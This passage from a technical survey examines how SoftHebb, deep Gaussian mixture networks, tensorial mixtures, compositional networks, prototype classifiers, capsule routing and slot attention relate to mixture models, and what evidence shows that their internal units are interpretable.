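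Some of this accuracy comes from the architecture and the classifier. With random, untrained weights in the hidden layers, the same networks reached 68.2% on STL-10 and 14.0% on ImageNet. SoftHebb's learning therefore added 8 points on STL-10 and 13 on ImageNet.

Two of the changes that made deep networks work also weakened the connection to a mixture model. First, the learning rule now moves only the unit with the strongest response towards the input and moves all the others away. The SoftHebb theorem that each unit's weights become a scaled average of its inputs assumes that every unit moves towards the input. Second, the weight vectors no longer all settle at length one, as they do in the theory. Journé and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when only some of them had.

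The other change is that each layer passes upward each unit's weighted sum minus the average over all the units at that position, with negative results set to zero. The softmax outputs, which are the responsibilities, control only how much each unit learns. When Journé and colleagues passed the softmax outputs upward instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80.3% to 54.1%, although they had not retuned most of the other settings for this version. The responsibilities probably carry too little information about each patch. The network therefore learns somewhat like a mixture, but many units can be active at once in the output each layer passes on.

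### Looking at the deeper units

The fourth layer of the STL-10 network has 6,144 units. Each has 13,824 weights, one for each of the 1,536 units in the layer below at each of nine positions, and nobody can view these weights as a picture. Journé and colleagues therefore used the same post hoc methods as for ordinary networks.

They first searched the data for the image patches that most strongly activated five randomly chosen units in each of the first and fourth layers. First-layer units responded to tiny patches with simple features that did not depend on the object in the photograph. Fourth-layer units responded to larger patches with more complex features and seemed to prefer particular types of object.

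Journé and colleagues also generated an ideal input for each unit. Starting from random pixels, they repeatedly adjusted the image to increase the unit's weighted sum, keeping the overall size of the pixel values fixed. This method reproduced the weights of first-layer units, as it should, and different starting images gave the same result. The images for deeper layers contained combinations of stripes, along with other shapes and textures, and became more complex with depth. They acknowledge that each image is hard to interpret precisely, which they say is common in deep networks.

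A third method, UMAP, plotted the test images in two dimensions according to a layer's outputs. The ten classes looked better separated after four layers than after one. But the plots reflect all of a layer's outputs together, and classes can separate even if no single unit represents a nameable concept.

Journé and colleagues repeated the patch search and the map with an untrained network, but they did not ask people to name the units or count how many had a clear subject. Five units are a tiny sample of 6,144, and the patches that activate a unit most strongly don't show what else activates it. The pictures suggest that some deep units respond to recognisable objects, but they don't show that these units are more readable than those of a network trained by backpropagation, because Journé and colleagues did not examine one in the same way.

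### Higher accuracy since 2025

Newer versions have narrowed the gap with backpropagation, though partly by giving up the features that connected SoftHebb to a mixture. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) improved hard competition until it was about as accurate as soft competition on CIFAR-10, though soft competition still finished slightly ahead. Journé and colleagues had found that hard competition did worse than random weights. If the new result holds more widely, accuracy depends less on dividing credit among units according to their responsibilities than those earlier experiments suggested.

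*Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025), which also trains its layers without labels, reports 81.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it reports 40.3%, against 34.1% for SoftHebb. But SoftHebb was run in an architecture designed for the new method, which lowered SoftHebb's CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 1.4 points.

Bringing back labels gave the largest improvement. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used soft competition to set the size of each weight change and backpropagation to set its direction. For example, suppose a unit has a softmax share of 0.8 and competitive learning would raise one of its weights by 0.032, towards the input. If a lower weight would reduce the classification error, the method lowers the weight by 0.032 instead.

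In the architecture that Journé and colleagues used, this raised accuracy from 80.4% to 86.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.1% to 53.7% on ImageNet. Backpropagation reached 87.0% and 58.8%, respectively. In ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, the method reached 73.1% on ImageNet, less than three percentage points below backpropagation. Competition contributed to these results. When Hua and colleagues kept the directions but made every step the same size, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 81.0%, and in a 20-layer network it fell from 86.7% to 63.2%.

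This method makes it harder to interpret the weights as averages, because a unit's weights can move away from the inputs for which it wins when that helps the classifier. The "prototypes" of an ordinary classifier do the same. Hua and colleagues did not examine what their units represent.

### Passing responsibilities up and samples down

A deep network can have a probability model in every layer if each layer treats the responsibilities of the layer below as its data. Gepperth and Pfülb (2021) built such networks in *Image Modeling with Deep Convolutional Gaussian Mixture Models* and gave a small example whose second layer a person can interpret.

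The example cuts each 28 by 28 pixel MNIST image into four overlapping patches of 20 by 20 pixels. A mixture of 25 Gaussians, shared by all four positions, computes its responsibilities for each patch. This gives 100 numbers per image, 25 for each patch, which are then modeled by a second mixture, with 36 Gaussians.

The first-layer means are pictures of patches. The second-layer means are lists of typical responsibilities, most of them close to zero because usually only a few components fit a given patch. A person can therefore read a second-layer mean as an instruction to put one patch at the top left, another at the top right, and so on. Gepperth and Pfülb traced one second-layer component this way and showed that it stands for a particular form of the digit 0.

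The network generates images by following the same steps in reverse:

1. It picks a top-layer component and draws a list of 100 numbers from its Gaussian.
2. At each of the four positions, it uses 25 of these numbers as probabilities for choosing a first-layer component.
3. Each chosen component draws a patch from its own Gaussian.
4. The network averages the patches where they overlap. This blurs the image, so a sharpening procedure then adjusts it to be more probable under the layer above.

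With a choice of two components at each position, a single top-layer component can produce 16 arrangements of patches. This gives the network some of the flexibility that a flat mixture lacks, while each patch still has only one cause.

Each layer also has its own loss, and no gradient passes between layers. In the stacks that Viroli and McLachlan studied, the layers share one overall likelihood, which is why different stacks can fit the same data equally well. Separate losses make training faster and let the designer use ordinary convolution and pooling, but training a layer cannot change the output of the layer below it. Viroli and McLachlan warn of this problem in an earlier kind of deep mixture, also trained one layer at a time, where an error in one layer affects all later layers.

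The example is easier to read because each patch covers about half the image, so the first-layer means already show large portions of digits, and because the network has only two layers. With smaller patches and more layers, a reader has to follow more choices to get from a top component to an image.

Extra depth also did not reliably help. In *A new perspective on probabilistic image modeling*, Gepperth (2022) added a linear classifier to a version with two mixture layers. It reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST and 89.6% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with more than 99% and about 91% for an ordinary convolutional network. Deeper versions were consistently less accurate. Another test measured whether networks could detect when an image came from a class absent from training. A single flat mixture did best on MNIST, while three layers did best on Fashion-MNIST and adding a fourth made the result worse.

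Gepperth also tested the generated images automatically. He trained a separate model on each class, generated 1,000 images per class and ran an ordinary classifier on them. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier correctly identified 94.5% of the images from a model with three mixture layers and 80.3% of those from a flat mixture. Its accuracy on real clothing images was lower than 94.5%, at about 91%, which suggests that the three-layer model's images were more typical than real ones. A model could score well on this test by producing the same image repeatedly, and the test evaluates only complete images, not the components inside the network.

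The hardest data in these experiments were colour photographs of house numbers, from a collection called SVHN. In the generated examples Gepperth displayed, those from two mixture layers were more varied than those from one, but he did not report classification accuracy. He also showed a "visual alphabet" of first-layer means for patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which look like the strokes and edges that make up the images. These means are readable, but they are not evidence that units in deeper layers are readable too.

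### Drawing every unit in the network

Sharir, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Tensorial Mixture Models*, designed a network in which every unit has a definite meaning in a single probability model. They divided each image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels and assumed that one of 32 Gaussians generates each patch. The choices of Gaussian for neighbouring patches depend on one another, because a stroke in one patch usually continues into the next. A table with the probability of every combination of choices would be far too large, with about 35 trillion entries for just nine patches.

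Their solution is to arrange the choices in a tree. Each group of four neighbouring patches has a hidden variable that influences all four choices. Each group of four such variables has another variable above it, and so on until a single variable covers the whole image. Every unit in the network stands for one possible value of the variable at its position. The weight from unit c to unit i in the layer below is a probability:

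wᵢ⁽ᶜ⁾ = P(child variable has value i | parent variable has value c)

These weights are never negative and sum to one for each child, so a person can read a weight of 0.7 as "this part usually takes that form". One can draw a unit by choosing the most likely value for each of its four children, then for each of their children, and so on down to the Gaussians. The result is an image patch that shows what the unit represents. This picture follows directly from the probabilities, whereas Journé and colleagues had to search for an ideal input to each deep SoftHebb unit.

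Sharir and colleagues showed images generated from randomly chosen units in the top three layers of a network trained on MNIST. Small strokes in the lower of these layers combined into larger pieces and then into complete digits. Choosing units at random makes this better evidence than picking the clearest ones would, but nobody counted how many units people could name or checked whether people agreed on the names.

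The most likely patch can also be a poor guide to what a unit covers. If the most likely value of every child has a probability of 0.7, a unit with four children produces the pictured combination only 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). If each child has four children of its own, there are 20 choices, and the pictured combination occurs less than once in 1,000 times. The other combinations may look similar, but readers can't tell from one picture, so a set of random samples from the unit is more informative.

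The same probabilities make the network robust when part of the input is missing. It can add up the probabilities of all possible completions in a single pass, whereas an ordinary network needs another method to fill the gaps first. On speech recordings from the TIMIT collection, both kinds of network identified the central speech sound in a short clip 78% of the time. When half the audio was missing, the mixture network's accuracy fell to 63%. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 34% when the gaps were filled with average values, and to 48% with a better method.

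These networks learn to classify their inputs as well as describe them. Sharir and colleagues combined a classification loss with the likelihood of the images, and on MNIST they gave the likelihood a weight of only 0.01. This small weight understates the likelihood's influence, because the likelihood covers hundreds of pixels and is numerically much larger than the classification loss. Even so, the labels partly determined which strokes and shapes the units learned. Sharir and colleagues note that too little weight on the likelihood makes the generated images worse, and too much makes the classifier less accurate.

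### A mixture over the features of an ordinary network

Generative networks with readable units have mostly handled small, simple images. To work with photographs of cars and aeroplanes, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues took standard networks already trained on ImageNet, removed the final classifier and modelled the remaining features with a mixture (*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2020).

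For each position in a photograph, the standard network, or backbone, provides a feature vector, which the method scales to length one. Each component has a mean direction μₖ and gives the feature vector f a density proportional to exp(30 μₖ·f). This is the same form as SoftHebb's components, but much narrower. Statisticians call it a von Mises-Fisher distribution. All the classes share the same components, but each class has its own probability for every component at every position:

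p(fᵢ | class y) = Σₖ αᵢₖᵧ pₖ(fᵢ)

If component k represents a wheel, then αᵢₖᵧ is large where cars usually have wheels. Wheels appear in different places when a car faces a different way, so every class has four such templates, which come to represent different viewpoints.

The network also has five occluder models, which represent things that might block the view and are learned from photographs that contain none of the objects of interest. At each position, the network compares the object model with the occluder models and counts only the best fit. The following example log-likelihoods for a partly hidden car show why this helps. Higher numbers mean a better fit.

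| Position | Car model | Bus model | Occluder model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| 2 | −3 | −7 | −8 |
| 3 (hidden by a tree) | −20 | −9 | −8 |
| Total without the occluder model | −25 | −22 | |
| Total with the occluder model | −13 | −21 | |

Without the occluder model, one hidden position is enough to make the network classify the car as a bus. The occluder model attributes position 3 to the tree, so the classification depends on the two visible parts of the car. The competition also explains the decision by marking which positions the network treated as hidden.

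Kortylewski and colleagues compared their network with ResNext, the ordinary network that supplied its features. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly.

| Test images | ResNext | Compositional network |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, fully visible | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Vehicles, 60–80% hidden by pasted objects | 55.9 | 83.3 |
| Vehicles in everyday photographs, 60–80% hidden | 73.9 | 91.8 |
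| The same, after training on artificially hidden vehicles | 89.0 | 91.8 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, fully visible | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, 60–80% hidden | 10.5 | 16.0 |

The compositional network's advantage is large when neither network has seen hidden objects in training. It nearly disappears when both have. The remaining gap of 2.8 points on heavily hidden vehicles in everyday photographs amounts to two of the 73 vehicles tested. With 100 ImageNet classes, the compositional network loses about three points on visible objects, and both networks usually fail when most of the object is hidden.

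Another experiment tested whether the generative model mattered. The training loss has one term for classification and two generative terms that make the components and templates fit the features. Averaged over all the vehicle tests with pasted or artificial occluders, the network scored 94.1% when trained with all three terms and 84.4% without the generative ones, about the same as the ordinary ResNext at 83.4%. Before training, when its components came from clustering alone, the network scored 87.0%, so training without the generative terms made it worse. On fully visible vehicles, removing the terms made almost no difference.

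This experiment is the clearest evidence from a deep network that generative training changes what a mixture layer does. It fits the earlier analysis of classifiers, in which training with labels alone can push a "prototype" away from the data. Once the components no longer describe typical features, the network can't reliably tell whether a position shows an unusual part of the object or something in front of it. But the result concerns robustness, and a network can be robust without being easy to interpret.

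As evidence of readability, Kortylewski and colleagues show the image patches that most strongly activate some of the components, such as the tail fin of an aeroplane, the side of a school bus, the number sticker on a racing car and the top of a bicycle wheel. They found components for similar parts with all three backbones they tried, but they chose the examples themselves. A component's mean is a list of backbone features that can't be viewed directly as an image, so they had to search for patches that activate it, as was the case for SoftHebb's deeper units.

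They also measured how well the network detects parts, locates occluders and estimates viewpoints, and concluded that its predictions are highly interpretable in all three respects. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks*, had already reported that an earlier version located occluders poorly and that the von Mises-Fisher mixture made it more accurate. Such measurements are stronger evidence than selected pictures because a network can score badly on them. They test whether a component's activity matches its label, but not what causal role the component plays.

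### Classifiers with Gaussian prototypes

Another family of image classifiers uses prototypes to explain each decision. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with learned prototypical parts and adds up the evidence for each class. It was about as accurate as a similar network without prototypes. ProtoPNet's prototypes are points, and later researchers replaced them with Gaussians, which turns the prototype layer into a mixture model.

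A Gaussian prototype has a width as well as a centre. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) points out that a wide prototype can respond strongly to distant inputs, while a very narrow one responds only to near-exact matches. At a distance of 3, a prototype with a standard deviation of 3 gives 61% of its maximum response and one with a standard deviation of 1 gives about 1%, so the explanation "this looks like that" can mean a close match or a loose one.

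The centre of a Gaussian over deep features is a vector of features that can't be viewed directly as an image, and designers have found two ways to display it. *A differentiable Gaussian Prototype Layer for explainable Segmentation* (2023) fits a mixture to the features of image patches and represents each component by the closest patch from the training data. The patch is real and easy to view, but people have to guess which of its properties matter.

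*This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (2024) instead uses an invertible network, which can convert any point in its feature space back into exactly one image. A prototype can therefore be drawn directly, even at the end of a deep network. The paper describes the resulting pictures as only "bird/car-adjacent", and people picked out the real photographs that seemed to match one of them. Exact inversion guarantees that a picture belongs to its prototype, but people may still not recognise what it shows. Training by gradient descent also gave better classification than EM, so here too the most direct way of fitting a mixture was not the most accurate.

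More recent work has begun to score the explanations. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier prototype networks because many of their prototypes focus on the same concept, which resembles the form of collapse in which components become near-copies of one another. The researchers cluster the features of a large pretrained vision model to get more varied parts for each class. They also propose two automated measures, a Distinctiveness Score and a Comprehensiveness Score. A network could score well on variety and still have prototypes whose pictures mislead people, so checking for that requires a different kind of test.

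### Accuracy, scale and evidence about the units

The table compares the hardest classification test for each design for which there is a figure for an ordinary network.

| Design | Data | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Evidence about inner units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb layers | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 26.1% | 58.8% | Pictures |
| Deep convolutional Gaussian mixture | Fashion-MNIST, 10 classes | 89.6% | about 91% | Pictures, plus a test of generated images |
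| Tensorial mixture | TIMIT speech | 78% | 78% | Pictures of units trained on MNIST |
| Compositional network | ImageNet, 100 classes | 94.2% | 97.1% | Pictures, plus scores for parts, occluders and viewpoints |

The compositional network used features already learned by backpropagation with ImageNet labels, and its test photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so its backbone had probably been trained on them. Its small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't mean that mixtures scale well to photographs. SoftHebb, which learned all its features without labels, lost more than half the ordinary network's accuracy.

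The designs also differ in how far down through the network a person can trace a decision. In the tensorial mixture and in Gepperth and Pfülb's small example, a person can follow the probabilities from a top unit to the pixels, but the pictured units came from networks trained on handwritten digits. In a compositional network, a person can trace a decision about a photograph down to a component such as "wheel", but that component is defined by features of an ordinary network, and the mixture doesn't make those features any easier to interpret.

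## Experiments in which higher units compete for the outputs of lower ones

In the networks described so far, training fits each component to the whole data set and then fixes it. Capsule networks and slot attention instead fit new components to every image. The data points are the outputs of lower units, such as one output for each part of an object or each location in the image, and the higher units compete to account for them. The resulting grouping shows which lower outputs went together in that image.

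This arrangement also avoids much of the limitation of having one cause per input. Each lower output still has a single cause, but an image produces many lower outputs, so several higher units can be active at once. The network can represent a cat on a chair with one unit for the cat and another for the chair, without needing a unit for the combination.

### Capsules and votes

A capsule is a group of units that together describe one thing, such as a nose or a face. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), each capsule has a vector whose length is the probability that the thing is present and whose direction describes properties such as position and size. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018), each capsule instead has a separate activation, which is the probability, and pose, a 4 by 4 matrix that can represent how the thing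 is placed relative to the viewer.

Each lower capsule i votes on the pose of each higher capsule j by multiplying its own pose Mᵢ by a learned matrix:

Vᵢⱼ = Mᵢ Wᵢⱼ

If Wᵢⱼ contains the spatial relation between a nose and a face, the pose of the nose predicts the pose of the face. That relation stays the same when the head turns, so the predictions, or votes, from the nose, eyes and mouth change together and still agree. Unlike an ordinary unit, which compares its input with stored weights, a higher capsule compares its inputs with one another and becomes active when it receives a tight cluster of votes.

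### One round of routing

Routing assigns lower capsules to higher ones. In EM routing, each higher capsule is a Gaussian, and the votes it receives are the data. Suppose three fully active lower capsules vote for a face capsule and a truck capsule, and a pose is one number instead of 16.

| Lower capsule | Vote for the face's pose | Vote for the truck's pose | Face's share before the round | Face's share after the round |
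|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Nose | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Mouth | 6 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The round begins with the M-step, which fits a Gaussian to each set of votes, weighted by the current shares. Both means are 5, but the standard deviation is 0.82 for the face and 3.27 for the truck. The M-step then computes each higher capsule's activation:

aⱼ = logistic(λ(βₐ − Σₕ (βᵤ + log σⱼₕ) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ))

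The logistic function turns any number into a probability. σⱼₕ is the standard deviation of the votes for the h-th number in the pose. Votes that agree have a small standard deviation, which raises the activation. rᵢⱼ is capsule j's share of lower capsule i. Training determines βₐ and βᵤ, while λ rises on a fixed schedule. With both β values at 0 and λ at 1, the activation is 0.58 for the face and 0.14 for the truck.

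The E-step recomputes the shares by Bayes' rule, with each higher capsule's activation as its prior. In this example, the density of every vote is four times as high under the face's Gaussian, and the face's activation is also about four times as high. The odds are about 16 to 1, so the face gets a share of 0.94. Hinton and colleagues usually ran three rounds.

### Where routing departs from a mixture model

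The activations take the place of mixing proportions, but they don't sum to one, so the network can switch each higher capsule on or off separately. When Hinton and colleagues replaced the activations with true mixing proportions, the error rate on their main test rose from 1.8% to 4.5%.

The other departure is more serious for anyone who wants a generative model. In an ordinary mixture, all the Gaussians compete for the same data, but here each one receives a differently transformed version, and a transformation can make votes agree more closely just by shrinking them. If the truck's matrices were ten times smaller, its votes would be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Their standard deviation would be 0.33, smaller than the face's, and the truck would win even though the parts fit a truck no better than before. If the matrices shrank to zero, all the votes would be identical.

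A proper generative model corrects for this with the determinant of each transformation, or predicts the poses of the parts from the pose of the whole and measures the error in those predictions. Hinton and colleagues call the second method the correct one but didn't use it because it requires inverting the matrices and repeating a multiplication in every round. They instead train the matrices by backpropagation to classify images, which discourages useless transformations. Routing therefore maximizes the probability of the votes rather than the probability of the lower capsules' poses. A higher capsule is a Gaussian over predictions of its own pose, so it doesn't fully describe the inputs it would produce.

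### Results on photographs of toys

The main test was smallNORB, a set of grey stereo photographs of toy animals, people, aeroplanes, cars and trucks. There are ten toys of each kind, five for training and five for testing, each photographed from 162 viewpoints under six kinds of lighting. The capsule network's error rate was 1.8%, or 1.4% when it averaged its predictions over several crops of each image. An ordinary convolutional network with more than 13 times as many parameters had an error rate of 5.2%, and the best published result was 2.56%.

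Hinton and colleagues also trained both networks on a third of the horizontal viewing angles and tested them on the rest. They stopped training the capsule network when its error on the familiar angles matched the ordinary network's 3.7%. On the new angles, the capsule network's error was 13.5% and the ordinary network's was 20%. This is good evidence that the design helps with generalizing to new viewpoints, because neither network had an advantage on the familiar ones.

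The error also depended on the number of rounds. It was 9.7% with one round, 2.2% with two, 1.8% with three and 3.9% with five. Pictures of the votes at the final layer showed them clustering around the correct class for a truck and a person, while a plane was misclassified as a car. These pictures show agreement about the whole object, but don't identify the lower capsules as wheels, wings or legs.

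### Whether routing builds a tree of parts

If lower capsules represent parts, higher ones represent wholes, and the routing shares represent which parts belong to which wholes, then routing produces a parse tree of the image. A person could use the tree to see, for example, which face a nose belongs to. High accuracy doesn't establish that capsules work this way, but several groups have tested it more directly.

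In *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) compared five routing methods with networks in which every connection had the same fixed strength. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.6% with three rounds of EM routing and 93.0% with uniform connections. They also trained networks with EM routing on smallNORB, then switched to uniform connections for the test. Accuracy was 91.2% with routing and 91.6% without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

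This last result matters for interpretability because it comes from an intervention. If erasing the assignments leaves the accuracy unchanged, they can't be essential to the network's classifications, however sensible they look. The test shows that routing can be superfluous, but it doesn't show that it always is. Paik and colleagues put one capsule layer on top of an ordinary 34-layer network, which may have done most of the classification before routing began. Their smallNORB error was also around 9%, far above the 1.8% in the original experiment, where extra rounds clearly helped.

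Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, looked for the parse tree that capsules are supposed to form. They studied 121 variants of the 2017 design, which measures agreement with a dot product and has no Gaussians. One set of networks had five capsule layers, with 16 capsules in each of the first four, and learned to recognise digits that had been shifted, rotated or stretched.

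In a real parse tree, the assignments should differ between images with different parts. Mitterreiter and colleagues measured this variation with a score that equals the number of live capsules in the next layer if a capsule sends its output to one at a time and to each equally often. Capsules in the second layer had seven live targets on average but scored only 1.7, and those in the third had about six and scored 1.8. An active capsule therefore nearly always sent its output to the same target, so the "tree" for one image mostly shows the network's fixed connections.

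The capsules did not behave like parts either. All 16 capsules in the lowest layer were active for practically every image, although a part should appear in only some images. Activations also changed when the researchers rotated or shifted a digit, although only the direction of the vectors should have changed. On CIFAR-10, the routing varied even less.

On average, nine of the 16 capsules in the third layer and ten in the fourth were dead, meaning that their activity was always close to zero. Mitterreiter and colleagues explain that the gradient for a capsule's outgoing weights is proportional to its activity, and the gradient for its activity is proportional to those weights, so when both are small, neither can recover. The networks still reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits with only about six live capsules in the fourth layer, too few to give each of the ten digits its own. The directions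 of the capsules' vectors must therefore have carried much of the information, and a diagram of the tree doesn't show those directions.

In *Vanishing Activations*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023) found that EM routing has the same problem with depth. They trained networks with one to ten extra capsule layers on five data sets. With three layers on MNIST, the capsules stayed active and accuracy was 98.7%. With ten layers on photographs of ten dog breeds, some capsules were active at first, but all were inactive by the end of training, and accuracy was 11.9%, little better than guessing. The most resilient of the three methods they tested learns its assignments directly, without a clustering step.

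In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) generated pictures of characters made from known lines, so that they could test finding the parts of an image separately from combining them into wholes. The 2017 capsule network needed more training images than an ordinary convolutional network to recognise the characters. When both received features from a network already trained to find the lines, they improved greatly and performed about equally well. The capsule network's main difficulty was therefore finding parts, which happens before routing. It was no better than the ordinary network at combining them, which is the purpose of routing.

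### Replies to these tests

Defenders can say that the critics tested the wrong version. Both Mitterreiter and colleagues, and Levi and van der Wilk, studied the 2017 design, and nobody has measured how the assignments vary between images in the shallow EM network that did well on smallNORB. Faulty code may also account for some poor results. Gritzman, in *matrix capsules with em routing*, lists errors common in public implementations, including numerical instability when a higher capsule has only one lower capsule. A Gaussian fitted to a single vote has zero width, the same defect that occurs when a component of a Gaussian mixture fits a single point.

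Other researchers have tried to produce a better tree. *Learning Compositional Structures for Deep Learning* (2020) notes that each part in a tree belongs to one whole, so a capsule's shares should be concentrated on one target, whereas in the 2017 design they were spread out. Penalizing spread-out shares made the networks better at detecting when the parts of an image had been rearranged, with similar accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is the most direct reply because it tests the structure as well as the classification. But concentrated shares are not enough for a parse tree, because a capsule that sends everything to the same target for every image also has perfectly concentrated shares.

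*Capsule Networks Do Not Need to Model Everything* (2022) uses a measure that is open to the same objection. It rounds the shares to a few levels, records the resulting pattern for every image in a class, and computes the entropy of these patterns. Low entropy means that a few patterns cover the class, which makes the routing simple to describe, but completely static routing would get the best possible score.

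Hinton later proposed GLOM, an architecture that represents parts and wholes without routing. In *Modern GLOM*, Modi and Rawat (2026) develop it by encoding the relation between a part and its whole as an angle between two vectors. They argue that routing becomes noisier as layers are added and that the representations of different wholes tend to become identical. They leave their quantitative results for a later paper, so it is too early to tell whether their approach produces the trees that capsules did not produce.

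### Slot attention

Slot attention gives up the tree and keeps a single level of grouping. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, start with an ordinary convolutional network, which produces a feature vector for each location in an image. A small number of vectors called slots then compete for these features:

1. The method draws the starting value of every slot at random from one learned Gaussian.
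2. It computes a score for each slot and feature, which is the dot product of a learned projection of the slot and a learned projection of the feature, divided by a constant.
3. For each feature, a softmax over the slots turns the scores into shares that sum to one.
4. Each slot receives the average of the features, in another learned projection, weighted by its shares.
5. A small recurrent network, the same for every slot, combines this average with the slot's old value.

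Steps 2 to 5 run three times. Applying the softmax over the slots forces them to divide the image among themselves. Ordinary attention applies it over the features, so every slot could concentrate on the same object and some features could go unused.

Without step 5, this is nearly the EM algorithm, with the softmax as the E-step and the weighted average as the M-step. *Attention* (2023) describes the basic update as exactly equivalent to an EM step on a Gaussian mixture. This holds only if the projections match, so that the method compares and averages the same vectors. The slots must also have equal lengths, or longer slots must have higher priors, because a dot product omits the part of the squared distance that depends only on the slot's length.

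The complete method is not a mixture model, because a slot doesn't define a probability density over features. It has no width or mixing proportion, and the recurrent network can move it away from the average of its features. The generative part is a separate decoder, which turns each slot into a picture and a mask. A softmax over the slots at each pixel turns the masks into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the pictures. Training reduces the difference between this output and the original image, without using labels or object outlines.

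### How well slots find objects

Locatello and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to compare the decoder's masks with the true outlines of objects, leaving out the background. The index is 0 for a random grouping and 100 for a perfect one. CLEVR6 contains rendered scenes of up to six simple solids, Multi-dSprites has flat coloured shapes, and Tetrominoes has blocks like those in the game Tetris.

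| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE, an earlier method | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet, an earlier method | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| Ordinary layers in place of slot attention | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

The Tetrominoes figure leaves out one of five runs, in which the slots divided the image into stripes. The last row suggests that the competition matters, though that network also lacked the repeated updates and had slots in a fixed order. Slot attention trained in about 24 hours, compared with seven days for IODINE on the same hardware, and still worked well on scenes with more objects than the training scenes had.

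These scores measure the decoder's masks, not the shares from the competition. In another experiment, Locatello and colleagues removed the decoder and trained the slots to predict each object's shape, colour, material, size and position from labels. The shares themselves then had an ARI of 78.0 on scenes with up to ten objects. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the shares are a better guide to which features a slot used, since a decoder can draw a cleaner outline of an object than those features would give.

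Objects with a uniform colour on a plain background are easy to separate. The ARI on Multi-dSprites fell to 69.4 when white shapes on black replaced the coloured ones, but it stayed at 98.5 on a greyscale version of CLEVR6. Locatello and colleagues expected difficulty with complicated textures and backgrounds. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Mixture Module* (Kirilenko, Vorobyov and colleagues, 2023) reports that slot attention does poorly on heavily textured synthetic scenes and on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

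### Putting the mixture back

Kirilenko and colleagues replaced the dot products with Gaussian densities. Each slot contains a mean and a variance for every dimension, and the method also updates the mixing proportions. Two groups of features with the same average but different spreads therefore get different slots, whereas slot attention can't separate them because it uses only the averages. The mixing proportions help show which slots are empty. A recurrent network still adjusts the means in every round, so this is not exact EM either, as the researchers acknowledge.

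The new slots improved the rebuilding of most kinds of image, but photographs remained hard. On COCO, a standard measure of the distance between rebuilt and real images fell from 129 to 122, though it varied by about 5 between runs. The image coder that both versions used scored 92 on its own, so most of the loss caused by the slots remained. On photographs of faces, the score got slightly worse.

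A full probability model also lets researchers ask whether the data determine the slots. *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) combines the mixtures from individual images into one mixture over the slots of the whole data set. It proves that, under its assumptions, the slot representations are then unique up to a specified set of transformations, even without labels. This addresses the worry that two equally good models could represent the same scenes in unrelated ways. It doesn't guarantee that the slots correspond to what people call objects, since a model could consistently treat a person and a bicycle as one thing.

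More probabilistic structure doesn't always improve the grouping. *Meta-probabilistic Modeling* (2026) fits a probabilistic relative of slot attention, and the model's ARI fell sharply as its regularization increased. Competition within a single image can also break down. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) describes how slots that start out different can become similar after an update, and are then hard to separate because they receive nearly the same share of every feature.

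### Training a network through rounds of EM

Capsules and slots both depend on good features from a backbone network, and training that network means passing the error signal back through every round of competition. Song, Kim and Shim (2021), in *Improving Gradient Flow with Unrolled Highway Expectation Maximization*, explain why the signal tends to vanish on the way. The effect of a score on its own share, r, is proportional to r(1 − r), which is 0.25 when r is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when r is 0.99. The backbone is therefore hardest to train when assignments are sharp, which is also when they are easiest for a person to read.

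Their remedy is to move each mean only part of the way to its new position:

μ ← (1 − η) μ + η × (the mean that EM would choose)

The first term carries the error signal from each round back to the previous one without passing through the softmax. With η at 0.2, about a third of the signal remains after five rounds by this route (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In ordinary EM, η is 1, so none of the signal gets through this way. Song and colleagues proved that these smaller steps still improve the fit of the mixture.

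On PASCAL VOC, a test of labelling every pixel in a photograph, a network with ordinary EM layers scored 77.6 when trained with two rounds and 76.3 with 16. With η at 0.2, it scored 77.8 and 77.7, and its best score was 78.2 with six rounds. The gain was small, but extra rounds lowered the score much less. Repeated updates also make gradients unstable in slot attention. *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) describes a different solution, which computes the gradient only at the point where the slots stop changing, so the gradient doesn't have to pass back through each round.

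### A visible assignment instead of a fixed meaning

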